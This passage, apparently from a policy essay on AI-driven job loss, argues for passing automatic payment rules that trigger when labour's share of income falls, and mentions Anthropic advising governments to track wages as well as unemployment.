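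That order saves money if mass unemployment never comes. But if it does, people would be seeking the most lasting protections when they had the least power to win them. Unemployment figures may also miss the problem, since wages could collapse while everyone still has work. Anthropic advises governments to watch wages and labour's share of income too. Congress could go further by passing the payment rules now and having payments start automatically when labour's share falls below a set level. Workers would then not need to win a new law after losing their influence, though a later Congress could still repeal the rules.
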